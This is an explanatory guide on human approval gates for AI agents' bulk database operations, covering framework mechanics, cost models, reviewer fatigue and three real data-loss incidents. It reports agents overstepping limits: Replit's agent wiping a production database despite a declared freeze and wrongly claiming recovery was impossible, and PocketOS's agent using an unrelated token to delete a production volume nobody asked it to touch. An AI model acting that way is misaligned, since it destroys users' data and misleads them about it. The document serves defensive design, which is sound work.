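# Human approval of bulk database operations proposed by AI agents

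## How a bulk database operation is held for approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Some agents have a tool that runs database commands and can change records a company depends on, such as customer accounts, orders and invoices. One command can delete or alter thousands of rows, and it is as short and easy to write as a command that changes a single row. A confirmation gate is a mechanism outside the model that holds such an operation until a person, the reviewer, approves or rejects it.

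Approval steps like this are common in agent products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve individual operations while the agent was running. The systems they name are mostly coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, so the figure is a poor guide to how many companies require approval for database operations. But Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, does list bulk data operations among the common reasons to ask for approval.

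### What the agent sends and what the database does

A language model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that consists of a tool's name and its arguments. For a database, the tool might be `execute_sql` and the argument a statement in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing data stored in tables. The raw call is the tool call exactly as it will run, which here means the SQL text and the database it will run against. The agent may also describe the call in the chat, for example by writing "I'll clear out the old trial accounts", but this description can be wrong about what the SQL does.

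A deletion normally has the form `DELETE FROM table WHERE condition`. The database deletes only the rows that satisfy the condition, which is called the predicate. The rows that a statement changes or removes are its affected rows, and a bulk operation affects many rows or a whole table. The predicate is optional. According to the *DELETE* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, a statement with no WHERE clause deletes every row and leaves a valid, empty table.

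Database transactions allow a change to be tried before it is kept. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* defines a transaction as several steps bundled into one all-or-nothing operation. BEGIN opens the transaction, COMMIT makes its changes permanent, and ROLLBACK discards them. If an agent sends a DELETE without BEGIN, however, there is no chance to review the result before it becomes permanent. Crunchy Data's *BEGIN*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that without an explicit BEGIN each statement runs in its own transaction, which commits as soon as the statement succeeds. PostgreSQL reports how many rows a DELETE removed only after it completes, and without BEGIN the deletion has already been committed by then.

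A deletion can also affect rows that the statement does not mention. Foreign keys link rows in one table to rows in another, such as each invoice to its account. The database designer decides what happens to the invoices when the account is deleted. Under the cascade option, according to Supabase's *Cascade Deletes*, deleting a row in the parent table also deletes all related rows in the child tables. Under the restrict option, the database aborts the deletion if any related rows exist. Cockroach Labs' *Foreign Key Constraint*, written for a different database system, advises caution with cascades because they do not list what they drop or update.

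### An invented example

Suppose a company sells software by subscription and keeps its customers in a table called `accounts`. The company and all its figures are invented. The table has 48,000 rows, of which 6,000 are trial accounts and 15,000 are inactive. Only 1,200 accounts are both. An employee asks the company's agent to remove the inactive trial accounts, and the agent proposes this:

```sql
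DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;
```

The statement is valid SQL and would run without an error, but it has OR where the request needed AND. It therefore matches every account that is either on trial or inactive, instead of only the 1,200 that are both. There are 6,000 trial accounts and 15,000 inactive ones, so after subtracting the 1,200 counted twice, the statement matches 19,800. It would delete 18,600 accounts that nobody asked to remove, of which 4,800 are trial accounts still in use and 13,800 are inactive accounts on other plans.

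The foreign key from invoices to accounts also has the cascade option enabled, so the same statement would remove 71,000 invoices, even though the word "invoices" appears in neither the request nor the SQL.

### From request to resumed run

Agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, now provide most of the components needed for an approval gate. *Human-in-the-loop*, from the documentation for the LangChain framework, describes a case very similar to the invented one, in which a user asks to delete old records and the model proposes a DELETE through `execute_sql`.

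The developer first writes a policy that maps each tool to a rule. In LangChain's sample, writing files and running SQL require approval, but reading data does not. When the employee's request arrives, the model responds with a tool call. Middleware, a layer of code between the model and its tools, checks the call against the policy. If the call requires approval, the middleware raises an interrupt, which stops the run before the tool executes. Nothing has reached the database yet, so no transaction is open and there are no changes to roll back.

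The framework then saves the state of the run under an identifier for the conversation, using a component called a checkpointer, so the program does not have to keep running while it waits. LangChain offers an in-memory checkpointer for testing and tells developers to use a persistent one in production, because anything held only in memory is lost when the process restarts. LangChain notes in its guide to SQL agents that a run can stay paused for as long as the stored state survives, and Cloudflare describes approvals that take months.

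The reviewer now sees the held call and decides. LangChain allows these answers:

- **Approve** runs the statement as proposed, and 19,800 accounts go.
- **Edit** runs a changed version. The reviewer could replace OR with AND, and the model would then receive the result along with a note that a person had replaced its call and that it should not send the original again.
- **Reject** skips the call and returns an error to the model, with the reviewer's reason if there is one. If the reviewer gives none, a default message tells the model not to retry the same call unless the user asks.

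Reviewers can also answer "respond", which is meant for tools that exist only to ask a person a question. If a reviewer uses it to refuse a deletion, the tool does not run, but the model receives the reviewer's message as a successful result and may continue as though the accounts had been deleted.

Some approval gates don't let the reviewer edit the proposed statement. LangChain's sample turns editing off for SQL and leaves only approve and reject. The documentation gives no reason, but a decent one would be that nobody but the editor reviews an edited statement unless a second person checks it. If the reviewer rejects a statement with a reason, such as "use AND, only accounts that are both", the agent tries again, and its next attempt also needs approval. *Human in the Loop*, from the documentation of the Strands Agents framework, describes a simpler design. In a terminal, its default prompt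 shows the tool's name and raw input and asks for y or n. Developers can also turn on a "trust" answer, which approves the call and all later calls to the same tool in that session. For a tool as general as `execute_sql`, that would mean approving statements the agent has not yet written.

The run resumes once there is a decision. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the same cycle for that company's framework. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, returns the pending items with a resumable state, waits for the application to approve or reject them, and continues from the saved state. Because it is the same run, the agent keeps the employee's request and everything it had done before the pause. The framework leaves it to the developer to involve a reviewer. OpenAI's sample code loops over the pending calls and approves every one without asking anybody,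 which is fine for illustrating the programming interface, but a developer who copied it into a product would have a pause with no reviewer.

### Where the resumption can go wrong

LangChain documents a case in which a statement can run even though a reviewer rejected it. Developers can attach a condition to a tool so that only some calls pause for approval. The framework evaluates the condition again when the run resumes, and if approval is no longer required, it runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's decision. This can happen when the condition depends on live data, but not when it depends only on the statement's text. For example, a gate might hold any deletion of more than 10,000 rows and recount the rows at each evaluation. An agent's statement to delete inactive accounts matches 19,800 rows, so it pauses. Before the reviewer decides, another job deletes most of those accounts, and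 the statement now matches only 9,000. If the reviewer then rejects the statement, it still runs because the new count is below the threshold.

Holding several calls for approval at once creates more risks. In LangChain's default mode, the reviewer's decisions go back as a list in the same order as the calls, so an interface that changes the order could attach an approval to the wrong statement. A newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, gives each call its own identifier and its own answer. But if an application sends several answers at once and one is malformed, the framework may execute the other calls and still list them as waiting for a decision. A second answer then makes it execute them again. Running the same DELETE twice usually does little extra harm because the rows are already gone, but running an UPDATE that adds ten dollars of credit to every account twice would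 credit each account twice. LangChain advises checking the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

The reviewer may never answer. Cloudflare's sample workflow waits up to seven days, then stops with an error. A separate sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises that a system should fail closed, treating the request as refused, if review times out or becomes unavailable. The same rule suits deletions, because removing inactive accounts can nearly always wait another day.

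### Wrong scope, wrong target, wrong goal

The OR in the invented statement is one kind of mistake, and a gate that handles it well might do nothing about others. Three kinds are worth separating because a reviewer needs different information to notice each.

An operation has the wrong scope when it acts on the wrong set of rows. Examples are the agent's statement and a DELETE with no predicate. A reviewer can detect this error mostly from the raw call and its effects. One who reads SQL can check the OR against the request. One who doesn't can still notice that the statement would delete 19,800 accounts when the company has only 6,000 on trial.

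A wrong target means that the operation runs on the wrong database. Companies commonly keep a staging database, a copy for testing, beside the production database that serves customers. Even with the statement corrected to AND, the agent could be connected to production when the employee meant staging. The SQL would be correct, and if staging is a recent copy, the row count would be about right too. Software firms that keep a separate database for each customer can likewise run an operation on the wrong customer's data. Where all customers share a table and a column tells them apart, the mistake is in the predicate, so the distinction between target and scope is less clear. The held call in LangChain's sample output contains the tool's name and the query but no database name, so a reviewer who saw only that could not detect a wrong target. OpenAI's cybersecurity guidance treats the target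 as an item to check separately from the action and its arguments.

The remaining problem is a wrong goal, where the operation does exactly what it appears to do, in the right place, but still should not happen. For example, the employee may have wanted the inactive trial accounts taken off a mailing list and used "remove" loosely. The AND statement would then delete those 1,200 accounts from the right database, even though the employee didn't want them deleted. Wang and colleagues argue that such problems are hard to engineer away, because requests are rarely precise enough to settle what the user wanted and the missing context is often not in the prompt. They also describe a hostile variant, in which a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file and so authorises whatever an attacker has put there.

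Wang and colleagues conclude that a person has to stay involved, since only people can supply their own intentions. This seems right, but it fits best when the reviewer is also the user. A database administrator who approves calls on behalf of forty colleagues may be very good at spotting a stray OR in a query but not know why the employee who made the request wants the accounts deleted, and that employee may not read SQL.

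### Two questions about any gate

A gate is justified when the losses it could prevent outweigh the interruption. Each pause stalls the agent and takes someone's attention. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that asks for approval dozens of times in one task, and they warn that people under that load become "OK-button machines". Their argument comes from a position paper and isn't based on measurements of database reviewers, but the burden is real enough that a gate on every statement would be hard to defend. However, agents have already destroyed production data, and a pause can prevent such losses.

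The second question is how well reviewers can tell right operations from wrong ones, as measured by the catch rate, the share of wrong operations they reject. Interrupts and saved state only deliver the statement to a reviewer. If the reviewer misreads `plan = 'trial' OR inactive` as inactive trial accounts and approves it, the company still loses the 19,800 accounts and 71,000 invoices, and the approval is recorded under an employee's name.

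## Deciding which operations to hold

Holding an operation for approval is worth the delay only when the operation is wrong and the reviewer notices. Whether to hold a given kind of operation therefore depends on how often it goes wrong, how often reviewers catch the mistake, how much harm the mistakes cause, and how much work and delay the reviews add.

### When a gate pays

Take one kind of operation, such as deletions from the `accounts` table, and compare letting them all run with holding them all. Six quantities matter:

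- p is the chance that a held operation is wrong.
- d is the catch rate.
- L is the loss if a wrong operation runs.
- R is the cost of one review, including the delay.
- f is the false rejection rate, the share of correct operations that the reviewer rejects.
- C is the cost of a false rejection, such as the employee's time and the agent's second attempt.

Without a gate, the company expects to lose p × L per operation. With a gate, it pays R every time. It still loses L when the operation is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which has probability p × (1 − d). It also pays C when the reviewer turns away a correct operation, which has probability (1 − p) × f. The gate is the cheaper choice when p × L is larger than these three costs together, and moving the missed losses to the left-hand side leaves:

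`p × d × L  >  R + (1 − p) × f × C`

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of preventing it. Suppose a review takes four minutes of an administrator paid $75 an hour, so it costs $5. Suppose also that reviewers reject 10% of correct operations, and each of these rejections costs $30. The company and all these figures are invented.

| Situation | p | L | Expected loss without a gate | Cost of the gate | Catch rate needed |
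|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent errs once in 100, data is gone for good | 1% | $40,000 | $400 | $7.97 | about 2% |
| Agent errs once in 1,000, data is gone for good | 0.1% | $40,000 | $40 | $8.00 | about 20% |
| Agent errs once in 100, data can be restored | 1% | $500 | $5 | $7.97 | none is enough |

When a mistake costs $40,000 and one operation in a hundred is wrong, the gate saves more than it costs even if the reviewer catches only 2% of the wrong deletions. A better agent weakens the case for the gate, because if it made a tenth as many errors, the reviewer would have to catch about 20% of them to justify the gate. If the company can restore the data for $500 and the error rate is still one in a hundred, a reviewer who catches every mistake saves $5 per operation and costs $7.97. Even if that reviewer never rejected a correct operation, the gate would only break even.

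### What a team can measure and what it has to guess

R is the easiest term to measure, because the gate can record when each request arrives and when the reviewer answers, but it varies with the length of the queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for notifying the person, for the answer, and for every period a task waits. It proves that no ranking computed separately for each agent gives the best order for answering, because each question delays the others. The agents in the model ask for missing information and the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't cover mistaken approvals. Approval requests queue in the same way, though, so R is higher for a deletion that waits behind thirty others than for one that arrives when the reviewer is free.

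A team can estimate f and C by reviewing a sample of rejected operations and deciding which were correct. A similar audit can estimate p, but wrong operations may be so rare that the estimate is imprecise. If an auditor finds no mistakes in 500 operations, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, since an audit of that size would find no mistakes one time in twenty at that rate. With a loss of $40,000, the catch rate needed to justify the gate is about 20% if p is 0.1% and about 3% if p is 0.6%.

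Measuring the share of mistakes that reviewers catch takes a deliberate test. The approval logs don't show it, because an approved mistake looks like any other approval until someone discovers the damage.

L is mostly a guess. A team can time a practice restore and price the staff hours, but the loss also depends on what happens after the mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that agents work in many steps, and that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. The loss therefore includes any work the agent builds on the mistake. If the hypothetical agent deletes the wrong accounts and then recalculates the quarterly revenue forecast from what is left, the forecast will be wrong too.

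Multiplying an average catch rate by an average loss can also greatly overstate what the gate saves. Suppose half of all wrong operations run on the wrong database and cost $79,000 each. Reviewers catch none of these because their screen doesn't show the database name. The other half cost $1,000 each, and reviewers catch 80% of them. The average loss is $40,000 and the average catch rate is 40%, which at p = 1% suggests that the gate saves $160 per operation. It actually saves $4, because reviewers catch only the $1,000 errors. The gate costs $7.97 per operation, so it loses money, even though the averages suggest that it saves about twenty times its cost.

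### Acting, asking and doing nothing

The inequality compares only two options, holding an operation for approval and running it without approval. A company can also forbid the agent to run the operation, and this third option changes the decision for operations where mistakes would be most expensive.

Horvitz worked out a general version of this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read the email on a user's screen and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. Plotted against the probability, the expected utility of acting is a rising straight line, and the expected utility of doing nothing is another straight line. The program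 should act only when the probability is above the threshold where the lines cross.

Setting the two lines equal gives a threshold of a / (a + b), where a is the cost of an unwanted action compared with doing nothing, and b is the gain from a wanted one. In the invented company, an unwanted deletion costs $40,000, and a wanted one saves the, say, $300 it would cost to have an engineer do it by hand. The threshold is therefore 40,000 / 40,300, or about 99.3%. An agent that is right 99% of the time falls short, so the company would do better to forbid these deletions than to let them run unreviewed.

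Horvitz then added a third option, asking the user. Asking about an unwanted action is usually less bad than carrying it out, and asking about a wanted action is usually less good than just doing it. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and it can be the highest of the three in the middle of the range. This gives two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one. Horvitz noted that a program doesn't have to calculate the utilities each time, because designers or users can set the thresholds directly. A written list of operations to hold is a crude way of setting them.

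LookOut asked users about their own wishes, so Horvitz had no separate term for wrong answers. A reviewer of SQL can give a wrong answer, and with a catch rate in the calculation the thresholds depend on how good the reviewer is. At p = 1%, with the costs above, running costs 1% of L, refusing costs $297, and holding costs $7.97 plus whatever the reviewer misses. The cheapest choice then depends on L:

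| Catch rate | Run if L is below | Hold if L is between | Refuse if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4,000 | $4,000 and $36,000 | $36,000 |
| 50% | $1,600 | $1,600 and $58,000 | $58,000 |
| 90% | $890 | $890 and $289,000 | $289,000 |

Better reviewers widen the range in which a gate is the best option, and with a catch rate below about 3%, a gate is never the best option. A gate on the $40,000 deletion needed a catch rate of only 2% to be better than no gate. But with a catch rate of 20%, the company's expected loss would be about $328 per operation, so it would do better to refuse these deletions, which would cost $297 each.

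*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves the same general pattern for agents that act on remembered facts which may be false. An imperfect check is useless when its result can't change the decision. This happens when the stakes are so low that the agent should act whatever the result, or so high that it should abstain even if the fact passes the check.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a common rule of thumb, that irreversible actions such as deleting files should always go to a person for approval. This is a sensible default, but it is wrong for the least and most harmful actions. Deleting a scratch table that the agent created ten minutes ago is harmless, even though it can't be undone. Dropping the production database would do so much damage that an ordinary reviewer's approval is not much reassurance.

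Some refusals don't depend on the expected loss. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's scheme with losses for interruption, questions, rollback and privacy, but rules out any external action when the agent's authorisation is unknown. The agent may still ask for authorisation. Similarly, a small expected loss doesn't give an employee the right to delete customer accounts.

### Making the mistake cheaper

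In the worked cases, the gate became unprofitable because L fell from $40,000 to $500. Databases offer several ways to reduce L by a similar amount.

Soft deletion marks a row as deleted and leaves it in the table. The agent's statement would become:

```sql
UPDATE accounts SET deleted_at = now() WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive;
```

An update that sets `deleted_at` would still have the wrong OR, and 19,800 accounts would still disappear from the company's screens. But the database removes no rows, so the deletion doesn't cascade to the 71,000 invoices, and an administrator can undo the change by clearing `deleted_at` wherever it holds the update's timestamp. The team has to revoke the agent's permission to run DELETE, or the protection depends on the agent choosing the update instead. Someone also has to purge the marked rows eventually, and that purge is itself a bulk deletion that can't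 be undone.

Point-in-time recovery uses a backup and a log of later changes to restore a database to its state at a chosen moment. It can undo mistakes that nobody foresaw, including bad updates, but it also removes valid changes made since that moment. If the deletion ran at 10:40 and someone notices at noon, returning the whole database to 10:39 also discards eighty minutes of valid orders. Administrators can keep those orders by restoring to a separate copy and copying the deleted rows back, but this takes skilled work, which is a large part of L.

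A database branch is a separate copy on which the agent can work without touching production. A wrong statement there does almost no harm, so the agent can run statements on the branch without approval. Somebody still has to decide whether to apply the change to production, but this is one decision instead of many.

Staging works on the same principle, keeping the agent's changes aside until a person commits them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a filesystem of this kind for coding agents. Claude Code could run commands freely on it, see which files each command had changed, and go back to an earlier state, but only the user could commit the result. They gave the agent 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage, for example a code checker that deleted source files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other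 3, the changes stayed staged, so the user could still refuse them. On 112 ordinary tasks, the agent needed 0.4 user interactions per task with the filesystem and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often. This is good evidence that undo can replace many approvals, though the study tested files, not databases. The interaction count also covers only requests that stop the agent partway. It leaves out the user's final review, when the user would have to catch the damage in those 3 remaining tasks.

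Rejecting a harmful operation is more reliable than trying to recover from it afterward. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a quick fix, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. But many of those users presumably thought they had backups.

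A company can repair a mistake from backups or logs only if someone notices it before the company discards the copy it needs. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed only later, and 8% were still unaware of it. People notice an empty table quickly, but an UPDATE that gives 3,000 customers a slightly wrong tax code may go unnoticed until the end of the year.

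Restoring a database can't always undo an operation's effects outside it. Suppose a company's billing provider copies the `accounts` table every night and cancels the subscription of any customer who has disappeared from it. Restoring the table the next morning doesn't bring back those subscriptions or recall the emails telling customers that their accounts are closed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while trying out a booking system. When the user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. The same paper lists cases in which an agent destroyed the means of recovery, which is a good reason to keep backups out of the agent's reach. Reading data can also be irreversible because, as Zhong and colleagues put it, a leaked credential cannot be unread.

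Recovery can replace a gate if it almost always works. In the invented case, a successful restore costs $500 and a failed one costs the company the full $40,000. If restores succeed 95% of the time, the average loss is $2,475, and a gate with a 50% catch rate still saves more than it costs. That gate stops being worth its cost once restores succeed more than about 97% of the time. For a reviewer who catches everything, the threshold is about 99%. A company that has never practised a restore has little reason to assume either success rate.

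### Three tiers for a database

These comparisons sort operations into three tiers, which a team can write down as a policy:

| Tier | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Run | A mistake is cheap, or the company can reliably undo it | Reading non-sensitive tables; changing one customer's phone number where the table keeps a history; any write on a disposable branch |
| Hold | A mistake is expensive and a reviewer has a fair chance of spotting it | Deleting or updating many production rows; deleting rows that cascade into other tables; purging soft-deleted rows |
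| Refuse | A missed mistake would cost more than having a person do the job, or the agent has no authority | Dropping the production database; deleting backups; switching off the audit log |

An operation in the refuse tier can still happen, but a person has to run it under their own login. On most assumptions, the hypothetical agent's database statement belongs in the hold tier. It would belong in the refuse tier if the company could not restore the accounts and its reviewers caught only one mistake in five.

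AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a similar scheme. Reads go ahead without approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and riskier operations such as deleting data need stricter approval, possibly from several people. AWS holds lower-risk operations than the cost condition would, since a low-risk write is rarely worth reviewing. It also advises teams to sort operations with fixed rules rather than a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent. If a reviewer gives standing approval for a routine operation, AWS recommends limiting that approval to a specific command or resource.

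Vendors differ on which operations need confirmation. MongoDB, whose database stores records as documents grouped into collections, publishes a server that gives agents tools for working with the database. As of October 2025, the server required confirmation by default before an agent dropped a database, dropped a collection or deleted many documents. It did not require confirmation for `update-many`, which can overwrite a field in every document of a collection. This omission is strange because overwritten values are as hard to recover as deleted ones. MongoDB's *Add user consent for the critical operations*, the internal request for this feature, had also listed single-document deletions, which the later default left out. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* shows a stricter configuration for another document database, which requires confirmation before an agent writes,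 replaces or deletes even one document.

MongoDB's server also lets a team refuse operations, either by disabling particular tools or by turning on a read-only mode that removes every tool that writes. The mode is off by default, but MongoDB's security advice recommends turning it on and also connecting through a read-only database account, so that the refusal doesn't depend on the server alone. Holding operations for approval is less reliable, because if the agent's client program can't show a confirmation request, the server runs the tool without one.

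### Why holding more can catch less

So far we have assumed a fixed catch rate. But if reviewers get tired or careless as requests pile up, the catch rate falls as the gate holds more operations, and an extra hold can make the company less safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and warns that nobody may notice it until something breaks.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect. Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately choosing many hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A guard let actions below some score run and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability followed this formula:

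`reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))`

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% at the 25th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

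Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard sent to the reviewer. Some dangerous actions got through because the guard never sent them, and others because the tired reviewer approved them. The results for three capacities were:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
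|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, sending everything to the reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending about two thirds. Turan also evaluated the guard alone, without reviewer fatigue, and counted missing an action that should be blocked as fifty times worse than a false alarm. In that case, sending almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

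The simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. Turan assumed the fatigue, chose the formula without fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. Turan separately tested whether reviewers agree about what is risky, using three personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45, a difference that reflects the prompts more than how database administrators judge risk.

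The simulation does show clearly how the harm would come about. Under Turan's formula, an extra review never lowers the total number of correct judgements, because even an exhausted reviewer gets one in five right. The harm arises when harmless operations push dangerous ones further back in the queue. Suppose the invented company holds 20 bulk deletions a day and its reviewer has a capacity of 25, so the reviewer is fresh for all of them. If the company also holds 80 single-row updates, spread evenly through the day, the average catch rate for the whole queue falls to about 56%.

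The cost condition should include the loss from this fall in the catch rate. At p = 1% and L = $40,000, the 20 deletions carry an expected loss of $8,000 a day. The lower catch rate lets through about $3,550 more of that loss, or $44 for each added update, on top of the $8 it costs to review the update. At the same error rate, holding the updates would make sense only if each faulty one caused a loss of over $9,000. The exact figures depend on an invented curve, but if reviewers' attention wears down at all, each added hold costs more than the time spent reviewing it.

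### Every write or only a few

The best argument for holding every write is that attempts to pick out the dangerous ones can fail. Turan's guard caught every dangerous action only when it also flagged nearly every safe one. However, Turan's set contained many ambiguous commands, and SQL is easier to classify because the statement contains the verb, table and predicate, and the database can count the rows. Triggers and stored procedures can still hide effects, so a team would do well to hold any statement it can't classify.

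If every write is held for approval, some users start approving everything automatically. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had done this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they hadn't simply stopped watching. But an interruption comes after the agent has begun to act, which may be too late for a DELETE that finishes in less than a second.

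Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that share held for a company's own agents, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would stop them about once in 125 calls. However, each call was classified without its surrounding context, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The share could be much higher for an agent that only cleans up customer records.

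Some direct evidence suggests that holding only irreversible operations can prevent much of the damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested what agents do when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake, which often leads them to undo correct work. A gate that stopped only irreversible calls, until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, cut this harmful over-correction by about 72%. A written instruction to produce evidence before reversing anything did nearly as well without a gate, cutting it by about 69%. The experiment did not measure how well people review database statements.

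On balance, the case for holding few operations is stronger, provided that the refuse tier covers the worst ones and the company has tested its means of undoing the rest. The number of requests each reviewer gets in a day matters more than the share of writes held. If an agent proposes six writes a day, the team can hold all of them and the reviewer will probably still read the sixth. At six hundred a day, the team has to choose which to hold. A team that doesn't yet know its agent's error rate could reasonably begin by holding every write and auditing the results. If 500 single-row updates contain no mistakes and a bad one would cost $200 to fix, a perfect reviewer would save at most about $1.20 per update, and the team can stop holding them.

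## Where the gate has to sit

Requiring approval for every write protects a database only if every write passes through the approval gate. Agents that have a database tool often also have a shell, which runs any command a person could type in a terminal. An agent can use the shell to start a script, open its own database connection or call a hosting company's interface, and all of these bypass a gate on the database tool. In each of the three losses below, the agent had written instructions meant to prevent this kind of damage, and the command that caused the loss was not a SQL statement.

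### Replit: an approval rule that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. After nine days of work, the agent wiped the app's production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the project file `replit.md` also contained instructions to show every proposed change first and make none without explicit permission. These rules were only text in the model's input, and no program checked for approval before a command ran. SaaStr concluded afterwards that Replit's architecture made a real freeze impossible to enforce.

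Lemkin's screenshots show the command as `npm run db:push`. This runs a script from the project, and scripts with that name usually alter the database's tables to match the definitions in the code. A gate on a SQL tool would not have received the command. A gate on shell commands would have, but the reviewer would have seen only three words, none of them about deleting anything. At the time, Replit also used one database for previews, testing and production, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken the command for a harmless development step.

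Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent's account of the deletion may also be unreliable, because the command's name and the explanation that it "panicked" both come from text the model generated afterwards. Lemkin described the project as a demo app, though the data was real.

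Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but reads production through a replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no writes. The structure of production changes only when the user publishes the app. At that point, Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The user's permission is now a step in the release process, and the agent has no other way to change production.

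### PocketOS: no SQL to hold

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes a data loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage at the hosting provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

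The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single web request with the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

A gate on SQL would not have caught the deletion, because the agent never sent a statement to the database. A gate on shell commands would have held the request, and the word `volumeDelete` is at least a clear warning. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and a reviewer could have made the same mistake.

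The written rules also failed. One that the agent later quoted banned destructive git commands, which act on a project's code history, unless the user asked for them. The rule doesn't cover deleting a storage volume, which is much worse than any of those commands.

About 30 hours after the deletion, when Crane wrote his account, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and he was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a volume deleted through the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same delay to API deletions.

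Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But Abdelwahab mentions limits by operation only for third-party apps, so a token for managing production's domains might still have been able to delete production's storage.

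### DataTalks.Club: a command the owner let through

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data-engineering courses, and teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything on that list.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata, Grigorev described what happened on 26 February 2026. He had moved to a new laptop and left behind the state file, Terraform's list of the infrastructure it manages. Without it, Terraform began creating a second copy of infrastructure that already existed. He stopped it and had his agent, Claude Code, delete the duplicates one at a time. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new laptop, and the agent overwrote the new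 one with it without his noticing. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish, and Grigorev let it proceed because that seemed logical. Because the state file now described production, the command removed the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the backups he could see. Amazon's support staff found a backup he could not see and restored it 24 hours later, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

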